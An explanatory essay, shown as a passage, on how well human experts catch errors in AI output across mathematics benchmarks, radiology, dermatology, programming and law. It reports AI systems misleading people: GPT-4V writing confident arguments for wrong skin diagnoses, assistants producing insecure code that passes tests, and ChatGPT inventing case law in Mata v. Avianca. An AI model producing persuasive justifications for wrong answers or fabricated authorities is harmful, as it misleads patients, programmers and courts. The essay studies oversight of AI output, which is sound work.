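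Experts may still catch a kind of error they have never seen before. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that a case fits no familiar pattern as a sign of real expertise. A pharmacist doesn't need experience with chatbots to notice a dose ten times too large. But this ability helps only when the error looks odd, and it can lead experts to reject good work that also looks odd. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some of the AI proofs First Proof's reviewers graded were correct but strange or clunky.

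### Disagreement as a ceiling

Disagreement between experts limits how accurate they can be. If two experts give opposite verdicts on whether an output is correct, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share *d* of outputs, their average accuracy can therefore be no higher than

1 − *d*/2

If two experts disagree on 20 percent of outputs, their average accuracy is at most 90 percent, and it is lower if they sometimes make the same mistake. Even if every output were correct, two experts who disagreed that often would reject at least 10 percent of them on average.

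Experts can also be inconsistent with themselves. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians used personality-test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, built a simple formula that imitated how each clinician weighed the scores, then compared the two on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used only what the clinician already knew, but applied the same weights every time. Consistency varies greatly between fields, and Feldon, in *Expertise*, cites weather forecasters as almost perfectly consistent.

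Even without outcomes, a user can test an expert's consistency by giving her the same AI output twice, some weeks apart. If she often changes her verdict, she can't be very accurate. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a checker who flags every long answer is also perfectly consistent.

Experts may also disagree about what counts as correct. The First Proof team accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, a common standard at mathematical journals. Scientific American reports that some proofs were borderline, which made the final scores slightly arbitrary. If graders can't always agree on a mathematical proof, they will probably find it harder to agree on a legal memo or an essay.

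### Errors in an expert answer key

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, often treat an expert's answer as if it were the outcome. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, released a new version that addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 percent. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

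Epoch AI announced in May, in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, but waited for a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), described the errors as "small but critical". Every model scored higher on the corrected version, so the flawed problems had understated the models' mathematical ability, but their ranking stayed much the same.

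Mathematicians are on Shanteau's list of good performers, so the number of errors is surprising. This may be partly because people who write such problems get little feedback. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so few people will work through one again to check the answer. Even the first public example contained a formula that made no sense, and apparently nobody told its author until *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed it out. The 42 percent figure is weak evidence about mathematicians' everyday work, which is rarely this difficult to check, but it does show that experts can write and vet an answer key without noticing that much of it is faulty.

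### Fields where experience adds only confidence

Some researchers argue that where feedback is poor, experience makes people more confident but no more accurate. Their best-known evidence is Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of long-term political and economic forecasts. Kahneman and Klein report that his highly educated, experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this more to the task than to the experts, because they think history is too complex for anyone to forecast that far ahead.

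Extra information can make people more overconfident. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which people read a case study in stages. As they read more, the gap between their estimated and actual accuracy widened. A chatbot that adds several paragraphs of background to a doubtful forecast could have the same effect on an expert.

In fields like these, an expert who overrules a machine may do harm. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgments with those of statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. But researchers had built those formulas from known outcomes. A chatbot's guess about whether a patient will attempt suicide has no such basis, so the review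 is no reason to prefer it to a psychiatrist's.

The sceptics' argument applies when people ask AI to forecast distant events, such as how a war will end, or to predict how someone will behave, such as which job applicant will succeed. It barely applies when an expert compares a quotation with its source or a drug dose with the patient's weight. Many outputs contain both predictions and claims that an expert can check. A political scientist who reads an AI's ten-year forecast for a country can notice an error about its constitution even though she can't tell whether the forecast will come true.

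She may then trust the forecast too much because she has corrected everything around it. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals and the people who watch them find it hard to tell where real expertise ends. Their example is a financial analyst who can judge whether a company will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced. If an AI report covers both questions, the analyst may feel equally qualified to check both answers.

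## Do clinicians catch AI errors that trainees and patients miss?

If expertise consists of lessons from past feedback, experienced clinicians should catch more of an AI's mistakes than trainees do, and trainees should catch more than patients. Researchers test this by mixing wrong suggestions with right ones and recording who follows the wrong ones. In most of these experiments, more experienced people follow less of the wrong advice, but they still follow a good deal of it. The main comparison between physicians and lay people is also weaker evidence than it first appears.

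### Radiologists, radiographers and their trainees

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the researchers had made 12 of these suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8 percent among moderately experienced ones and 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

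These figures roughly show how well each group checked the AI's suggestions. Every group rejected about 20 percent of the correct ones. The very experienced readers caught at least 45 percent of the errors, and the inexperienced readers at least about 20 percent. The true catch rates may be higher, because a reader could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong grade. But the inexperienced readers may have done little better than someone who rejects one suggestion in five at random.

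Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had radiologists read the same scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, which shows more directly what the AI changed. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as a looping blood vessel, as an aneurysm. Three of the readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists, and three were neuroradiologists with 4 to 14 years in the specialty. Each group gave 30 ratings of the falsely marked spots:

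| Ratings of the AI's false findings | Residents | Radiologists | Neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly not an aneurysm", without AI | 19 | 18 | 19 |
| "Certainly not an aneurysm", with AI | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Follow-up MRI recommended, without AI | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Follow-up MRI recommended, with AI | 21 | 9 | 6 |

When they read alone, the three groups were about equally sure that these spots were harmless. The residents knew enough to dismiss most of the spots on their own, but not to keep doing so once the AI disagreed. They were the only group whose assessments changed by a statistically significant amount.

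The residents also gained the most from the AI. They found 69 percent of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI, while the neuroradiologists found nearly all of them either way. Some unnecessary follow-up scans might be acceptable when a resident would otherwise miss almost a third of aneurysms.

With only three readers at each level, one unusually trusting resident could have greatly affected the result. Kim and colleagues also showed all the readers five correct AI findings beforehand to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Both steps probably encouraged the readers to follow the AI.

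Radiographers, who take X-ray images, show a similar but less certain pattern. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers judged X-rays of arms and hands before and after seeing an AI's assessment. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 points among students and 14.7 points among radiographers. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among radiographers. One would expect this pattern if the radiographers were checking the AI's assessment against their own knowledge.

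But the radiographers made only 39 final decisions on cases that the AI got wrong, so their loss of 4.3 points amounts to about two decisions. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on their phones, and the AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, making it far less accurate than a hospital would want.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments more as a source of hypotheses than as proof. Readers in an experiment know that no patient will suffer from their mistakes. They also see more AI errors than they would at work, which could make them either more suspicious of the AI or more used to deferring to it.

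### An experiment with patients and physicians

Everyone in these experiments had some training in reading medical images. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) included people with no such training in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They recruited 623 members of the public, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. Nature Medicine published the research in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

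The members of the public looked at photographs of 12 skin marks and decided whether each was a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They first read a short tutorial on the usual warning signs, such as an asymmetrical shape or an irregular border. An AI system trained on skin images also judged each photograph. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two for every participant.

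The physicians and students had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, the rash of Lyme disease, or a lymphoma of the skin. The rest each showed one of 30 other common conditions. The AI was right on about 79 percent of these cases.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation. One group saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence level. A second group also saw a heat map of the image regions that influenced the diagnosis, and a third saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The fourth read a short explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can interpret images. Half of the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's from the start.

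With the AI's help, the public's accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. Almost all of this came from harmless moles that people would otherwise have taken for cancer. Their accuracy on melanomas barely changed. The effect of the AI's advice depended on whether it was right and on how the system explained it:

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
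| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Language-model text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This would happen if explanations make people follow the AI more often without helping them see when they should. Whether lay people benefit overall then depends on how often the AI is wrong.

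The evidence for the language model's extra influence is weaker than the table suggests. The gap between its effects when right and when wrong was significantly larger than with the diagnosis alone, but the additional loss on wrong diagnoses, about 6 points, could by itself be due to chance. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of explanation. Chanda and colleagues found a similar result in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024).

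### Why the language model's explanations persuaded people

In this experiment, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V each photograph with another system's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain briefly why that diagnosis applied. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V therefore produced an argument for it.

In one case, the AI classified a photograph of a harmless but unusual-looking mole as melanoma. The explanation noted that one half of the mole didn't match the other, a standard warning sign of melanoma. Anyone could see some asymmetry in the photograph, so the explanation would seem to pass a check, but a lay person wouldn't know that harmless moles of this type are often asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely cited features that weren't there and more often relied on ones that were faint or only partly present.

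A lay person could do little with such a text except compare it with the picture, and reading it may have changed what they saw. Xu and colleagues suggest that someone who has just read about an "irregular border" will tend to find one in an ambiguous image. With a heat map, by contrast, the user has to work out why the highlighted area matters. Xu and colleagues also suggest that because fluent text is easy to follow and feels complete, people may think they understand the diagnosis when they don't.

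Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness, but they agreed only moderately. When the AI's diagnosis was right but its explanation was poor, lay people gained more from poor text than from poor heat maps or poorly chosen photographs, so they evidently didn't discount the text for its bad reasoning. When the diagnosis was wrong, the language model's text weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy.

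A wrong explanation can also make a later visit to the doctor harder. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes patients who arrive convinced of a chatbot's diagnosis. The doctor then has to diagnose them and also talk them out of the chatbot's answer.

The instructions to GPT-4V may have made it more misleading. Xu and colleagues told it to list only features it was certain of and say nothing else, which they acknowledge may have made its tone more confident. A chatbot free to question the diagnosis might mislead people less. They ran the experiments in 2024, and GPT-4V is now an old model.

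### Did the physicians resist, or did they have little to lose?

The physicians appeared to behave quite differently. They put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5 percent of cases without help and in about 33 percent with the AI. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. The language model's text helped them least, with a gain of 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis alone, though this difference was not statistically significant.

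In Zewe's MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the AI's explanation to form their opinion.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A physician who is right 11.5 percent of the time can lose at most 11.5 points by following bad advice. Lay people started at about 70 percent, so they could lose far more. Those who read the language model's text lost 21.1 points, or about 30 percent of their correct answers. If the physicians had been just as easy to mislead, they would have lost only about 3.5 points.

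Such a small loss would have been hard to detect. Each of the four explanation groups contained about 38 physicians, who together saw about 95 wrong diagnoses. If these cases were about as hard for them as the others, each group had at most about 11 correct answers to lose. A 30 percent loss would be three or four answers, which chance could easily produce.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a physician rejected the AI's advice. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is psoriasis, the AI's diagnosis is pityriasis rosea, and the patient has Lyme disease. If the physician switches to pityriasis rosea, her accuracy stays at zero, as it would if she had ignored the AI, even though she has accepted a wrong diagnosis. A better measure would be how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

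Another problem with Xu's explanation is that having a diagnosis in mind helps someone reject a wrong suggestion mainly when their own diagnosis is right, or at least rules the suggestion out. In this experiment, the physicians' first choice was wrong almost nine times out of ten. They were primary care physicians, not dermatologists, and they worked from a single photograph without the patient's history or a physical examination, so despite their medical expertise they were closer to novices on this task.

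The physicians also passed over many correct suggestions. When the AI was right, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in at most about 42 percent of cases and listed it among their three possibilities in up to 75 percent. The 42 percent figure assumes that they never ranked the correct diagnosis first when the AI was wrong. Listing a diagnosis without ranking it first is sensible for a doctor who can order more tests, but some of the physicians' apparent resistance to wrong advice may have been general caution toward the AI.

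Such caution can make physicians less accurate. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76 percent on written diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so having an expert check the output did not produce the best result. The physicians may have rejected GPT-4's good answers, or they may have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

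The physicians' confidence gives better evidence that they evaluated the explanations. When the AI was wrong, confidence matched accuracy more closely among physicians who read the language model's text than among those who saw the other explanations. Among lay people, the text had the opposite effect. Perhaps a physician who read a weak argument for a diagnosis became less sure of it, even if she couldn't name the correct disease. That would be useful, because an unsure physician can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

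### What the medical students add

The public and the physicians did different tasks, so comparing them can't separate the effect of medical knowledge from the effect of the task. The 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians, so comparing those two groups avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues report that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and that wrong language-model explanations misled them more easily.

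Some people were "deferential", meaning that they got cases right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, and 7.3 points higher among people who knew less about skin disease than among those who knew more.

But people can meet this definition without deferring to the AI. Each participant saw only two or three cases in which the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 percent of the time would have about a three in four chance of getting all of those cases wrong. Xu and colleagues would then count her as deferential. If students know less dermatology than physicians, more of them will fall into this category even if they are no more inclined to follow the AI.

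The difference may also partly reflect how willing people are to check an answer that looks right, regardless of their medical training. Participants answered three short puzzles, similar to the bat-and-ball problem, in which the obvious answer is wrong. High scorers were less likely to be deferential, and this was statistically the clearest association in the analysis.

The students already have some medical training, so they can't stand in for patients, and the comparison between physicians and the public still depends on two different tasks. A direct test would have physicians judge the same moles and melanomas as the public. Physicians would presumably get many right on their own, so researchers could see whether they kept their correct answers when the AI gave different ones.

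### Seeing the AI's answer first

If clinicians catch errors by comparing the AI's answer with their own, they should do worse when they see the AI's answer before forming their own. Xu and colleagues found some evidence of this. Among lay people, showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points, although this could be due to chance. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, in the group that read the language model's explanations.

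The 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of explanation and order, so each combination had only about 19 people, and a 19-point increase represents three or four of them. The order also made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. This may be because the AI was right about four times out of five, so following it more often helped in some cases and hurt in others.

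Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents graded mammograms alone, then four weeks later saw their original grades together with the AI's assessment. They changed only 9.7 percent of their 2,230 grades, but they identified 82.3 percent of the cases that two experts judged suspicious, up from 72.0 percent. This is encouraging, but no group saw the AI's assessment first, and some of the improvement might have come from looking at the images again.

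### Experienced clinicians who still followed wrong advice

*Do as AI say* (Gaube et al., 2021) gives more reason to doubt that expertise protects clinicians from AI errors. Physicians in the study saw chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human expert. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, while physicians with less experience of X-rays did not. But wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever source the researchers named, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI evidently did not ensure that they would catch its errors.

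Training physicians in AI literacy doesn't fully solve the problem either. Sánchez reports that in a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, an AI model's wrong advice still misled physicians who had this training. Because all of them had received it, the trial can't show whether the training helped.

Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that years of experience did not reliably predict how much AI helped or harmed a radiologist. The mammography and aneurysm results don't necessarily conflict with this, because they concern how people respond when the AI is wrong, while the overall effect of AI also includes what people gain when it is right. In the aneurysm experiment, the residents gained more from the AI's correct findings and lost more from its false ones. Two radiologists with very different levels of experience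 could therefore get the same overall benefit from AI, even if one was much better at catching its errors.

Clinicians may also catch obvious mistakes in individual cases but fail to notice that a system is unreliable. Sánchez describes an AI model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use when researchers tested it independently. It scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The clinicians who used the model had not detected this weakness in their routine work. It became clear only when researchers compared many predictions with patients' outcomes.

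## Do experienced programmers catch faulty AI code?

Programmers get some outcome feedback within seconds. A compiler rejects code that breaks the language's rules, and a test checks whether the code gives the right answer for a chosen input. This feedback especially helps beginners, since people who only read a chatbot's answers to programming questions often overlook the errors. Expertise matters most for faults that compilers and tests don't reveal, such as security holes, code that will be hard to change later, and code that solves the wrong problem. Experienced programmers probably catch more of these faults, but few researchers have tested this directly, and knowledge of the particular kind of fault may matter more than years on the job.

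### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Suppose a website lets users open files in a folder called /safedir and must refuse requests for anything else. An AI writes this function in Python:

```python
def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The programmer runs two tests, and both pass. A request for /safedir/report.txt opens the report, and a request for /etc/passwd, a system file that lists user accounts, returns nothing. But the function also opens /safedir/../etc/passwd, because that path starts with /safedir. Two dots in a file path mean "go up one folder", so this path leads to the system file.

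An experienced reviewer would ask who supplies the path, since a stranger might choose one to do harm, and whether the text that the function checks always corresponds to the file that the computer opens. The two can differ when the path contains two dots, or when a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, leads from inside the folder to a file elsewhere. A folder named /safedir-old would also pass the check. The usual fix is to work out the file's real location first and then check that it lies inside the folder. Anyone could see that the function fails when tested on a path with two dots, but it takes expertise to think of that test.

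The task and the faulty check come from an experiment in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava et al., 2022). One participant asked an AI for such a function, got one that checked only the start of the path, and submitted it.

Misread requirements are harder to test for, because the tests are often based on the same misreading. For example, an insurer might refund part of the yearly premium when a customer cancels. If the code counts the day of cancellation as insured and the contract does not, every refund is one day short, and only someone who knows the contract would notice.

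*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) illustrates this on a small scale, though with AI reviewers instead of people. Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, on every run. When the bugs depended on less obvious rules of a particular field, the detection rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages mean little by themselves.

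### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good code or pass bad code. The best evidence of this comes from benchmarks that test an AI's solutions to real tasks from software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that at least 59.4 percent of the problems audited in one popular benchmark had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen to audit problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark may be much lower. It recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

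OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents examined these, a researcher judged 200 to be broken. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults in those were not counted.

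Some tests checked for details the task never mentioned, so they failed working code. Others covered too little of the requested feature and passed incomplete solutions. The engineers considered low coverage the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the AI-assisted review. The engineers may have been better at noticing what a test left out, but nobody knows which figure is more accurate.

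The best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, and some of the work that passed may have been incomplete. A programmer who relies on a few tests of her own may also accept incomplete work, and she usually doesn't have five engineers to review those tests.

Sound tests can still miss things that matter to the people who maintain the code. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes. Most of the fixes had passed the benchmark's tests, but METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of those. Some fixes were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't solve the original problem. The AI systems dated from 2024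 and 2025 and could not revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer normally would.

The maintainers' judgments were unreliable too. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted, without knowing who had written what, and approved only 68 percent. Some of this disagreement may have arisen because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. METR adjusted for the disagreement by dividing the approval rate for AI fixes by 0.68. This is equivalent to using the earlier formula for an AI's error rate with a false-alarm rate of 32 percent and a hit rate of 100 percent. If the maintainers also approved some bad fixes, the true share of unacceptable AI fixes would be higher than METR's estimate.

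### Early evidence on security

Perry and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks that involved security. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without AI. Everyone could search the web.

| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
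| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restrict access to a folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The overall difference was not quite statistically significant after adjustment for the participants' backgrounds (p = 0.056). People who had never taken a security class also wrote less secure code, and the estimated effect was about as large as the effect of using the AI.

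On the message-signing task, the AI gave one participant code that lacked a line for loading a library. After an error message revealed this, the participant added the line, wrote some tests and submitted the code when they passed, but the code was insecure. The quick feedback that exposed the trivial fault probably made the serious one easier to miss.

Participants with security experience were more selective on two of the five tasks. They copied 9 percent of the AI's outputs for the encryption task, while the other participants copied 22 percent. For the database task, the figures were 7 percent and 25 percent. The two groups differed little or not at all on the remaining three tasks. Copying is only a rough measure of checking, because someone might copy good code or rewrite bad code. But 87 percent of the secure answers from the AI group differed substantially from anything the AI had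 written.

AI users were also more confident that their code was secure. On the folder task, those who wrote insecure answers rated their trust in the AI at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure ones. The secure group had only about four people, so this gap is suggestive at best.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, and other early work was less alarming. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which programmers who used AI to write C introduced only 10 percent more security bugs than those who didn't. AI code still has security faults, but estimates of how common they are vary widely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one report in which 45 percent of AI-written samples failed security tests. It also cites an automated scan of public code that found a weakness in 12.1 percent of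 Python files attributed to AI, though such scans count only the weaknesses they can detect.

### Strong and weak students

In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students in an introductory course write a short C++ program to report whether a list of numbers contained more positive or more negative ones. The students could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. All but one finished within the 35-minute limit, but they used the AI very differently.

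The stronger students used Copilot to write code they already had in mind and ignored suggestions that didn't fit. Ten students had trouble understanding the problem or managing their work on it, and they accepted 34.1 percent of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with 24.5 percent among the other eleven. Acceptance rates alone don't explain who struggled, however, since the student who failed to finish had accepted only 18 percent.

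One student misread the task and began counting odd and even numbers, and Copilot supplied long blocks of code for that wrong problem. ChatGPT correctly pointed out that some variables had no starting value, but fixing this couldn't make the program solve the right problem. The tests kept failing, and the student blamed the spacing of the output. Once the student had reread the instructions and noticed the mistake, the correct program took three minutes. It may take some expertise to work out why a test has failed, even though anyone can see that it has.

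Another student copied a solution from ChatGPT, asked the researcher how a loop stops, and eventually passed every test. Nothing in the test results showed that the student didn't understand the program. Passing tests this way may also keep students from learning. Other researchers have examined this possibility in a trial of engineers learning a new library.

The course had included AI tools from the first day, and the professor often discussed their bad suggestions in class. This evidently didn't enable all the students to recognise the AI's mistakes. But the sample was small, and one of the researchers taught the course. The students were also all beginners, so the results can't show how professionals would do.

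### Junior and senior reviewers

A direct test would give junior and senior programmers the same AI-written code, some of it faulty, and compare their hit rates and false-alarm rates. Few studies from 2025 or 2026 use a similar design.

One of the closest studies, *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), observed developers using AI on security-related work. A participant with about a year and a half of professional experience caught a critical flaw in the permissions code that more senior participants missed. A more experienced developer found further weaknesses by systematically questioning the AI after the code was finished. The study attributes both successes to security knowledge and deliberate checking habits. Two individual cases can't show that seniority is unimportant, but they fit the earlier point that professionals may be expert at some of their profession's tasks and not others.

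Larger studies mostly compare the people who submit code. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,953 proposed changes from 1,719 developers who had AI write code for them. The less experienced developers produced more code and left more of the checking to reviewers. They may have been unable to find the faults themselves, or may have expected someone else to find them.

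### Experts who misjudged the tool

An expert may judge each piece of code well and still be wrong about whether the AI helps her. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI could be used on each task.

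Before the tasks, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI.

The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's outputs, and most said they made major changes to clean up what they kept. Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in quality between work done with AI and work done without it. Nobody counted the errors that the developers missed, so the trial can't show what share they caught, but the results are what one would expect if they checked carefully and lost time doing so.

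The developers also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. The correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, and their experience gave them no direct feedback on that. A developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, so she never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

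METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and in February reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Among the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Among the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

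Both intervals are consistent with no effect, and METR considers the figures "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore probably left out the work that AI helped with most. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 may have made this worse. METR thinks developers were probably working faster with AI by early 2026.

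The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The measured slowdown could therefore be unrepresentative of his work as a whole, but this doesn't explain why developers misjudged AI's effect on the tasks they did submit.

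Surveying developers avoids having to take their tools away, but it relies on the kind of estimate that turned out to be wrong in 2025. METR (2026) surveyed developers in May about speed and value, and warned that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

### When there is too much code to check

Even good reviewers can't catch errors in code they don't read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. It covers 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, but by then the total number of changes had grown 3.1 times while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

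Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. Humans reviewed 68 percent of changes, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on about 21 percent, down from about 39 percent. AI reviewers covered about 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Reviewers can check code carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't show exactly how much scrutiny declined.

The company's revert rate, the share of changes that undo an earlier one, stayed roughly flat, declining slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The results are much weaker evidence that reviewers or their automated replacements were catching the errors.

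A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Suppose 4 percent of changes are faulty and the team finds and reverts half of them, for a revert rate of 2 percent. If the faulty share doubles to 8 percent but the team finds and reverts only a quarter of the faulty changes, the revert rate stays at 2 percent, while the share of changes with undetected faults triples from 2 to 6 percent.

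He and colleagues give other reasons for caution. Rapid growth in the number of changes dilutes the revert rate, and developers may have used AI mainly for safer changes. Reverts also miss defects that someone fixes later, failures in running systems, and code that works but is hard to maintain. A security hole like the one in the file-opening function might remain for years without prompting a revert.

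Data from other companies suggest that such problems may be growing. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Individual output had risen by May 2026, but bugs per developer and incidents per change had grown several times faster. Faros has a commercial interest in the subject, and its figures don't show whether AI caused the increase. They include faults that a revert rate can miss, but only those that someone noticed.

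## Does legal training help people detect fabricated or misstated authority?

A lawyer who files a brief with a bad citation may not learn of the mistake unless she, the other side or the judge finds it. Legal training probably helps people catch misstated authority much more than fabricated authority. Fabricated authority is a cited case, statute or quotation that doesn't exist, and almost anyone can discover this by looking it up in a good database. Misstated authority is a real source cited for something it doesn't say, and to catch it, a person has to read the source and understand what the court decided. No published experiment seems to have measured how much legal training helps, and most of the evidence is indirect.

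The best-known example of fabricated authority is Mata v. Avianca, in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the penalty was $5,000, and the court found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "conscious avoidance". The lawyers could have found out that the cases were fake without knowing more law.

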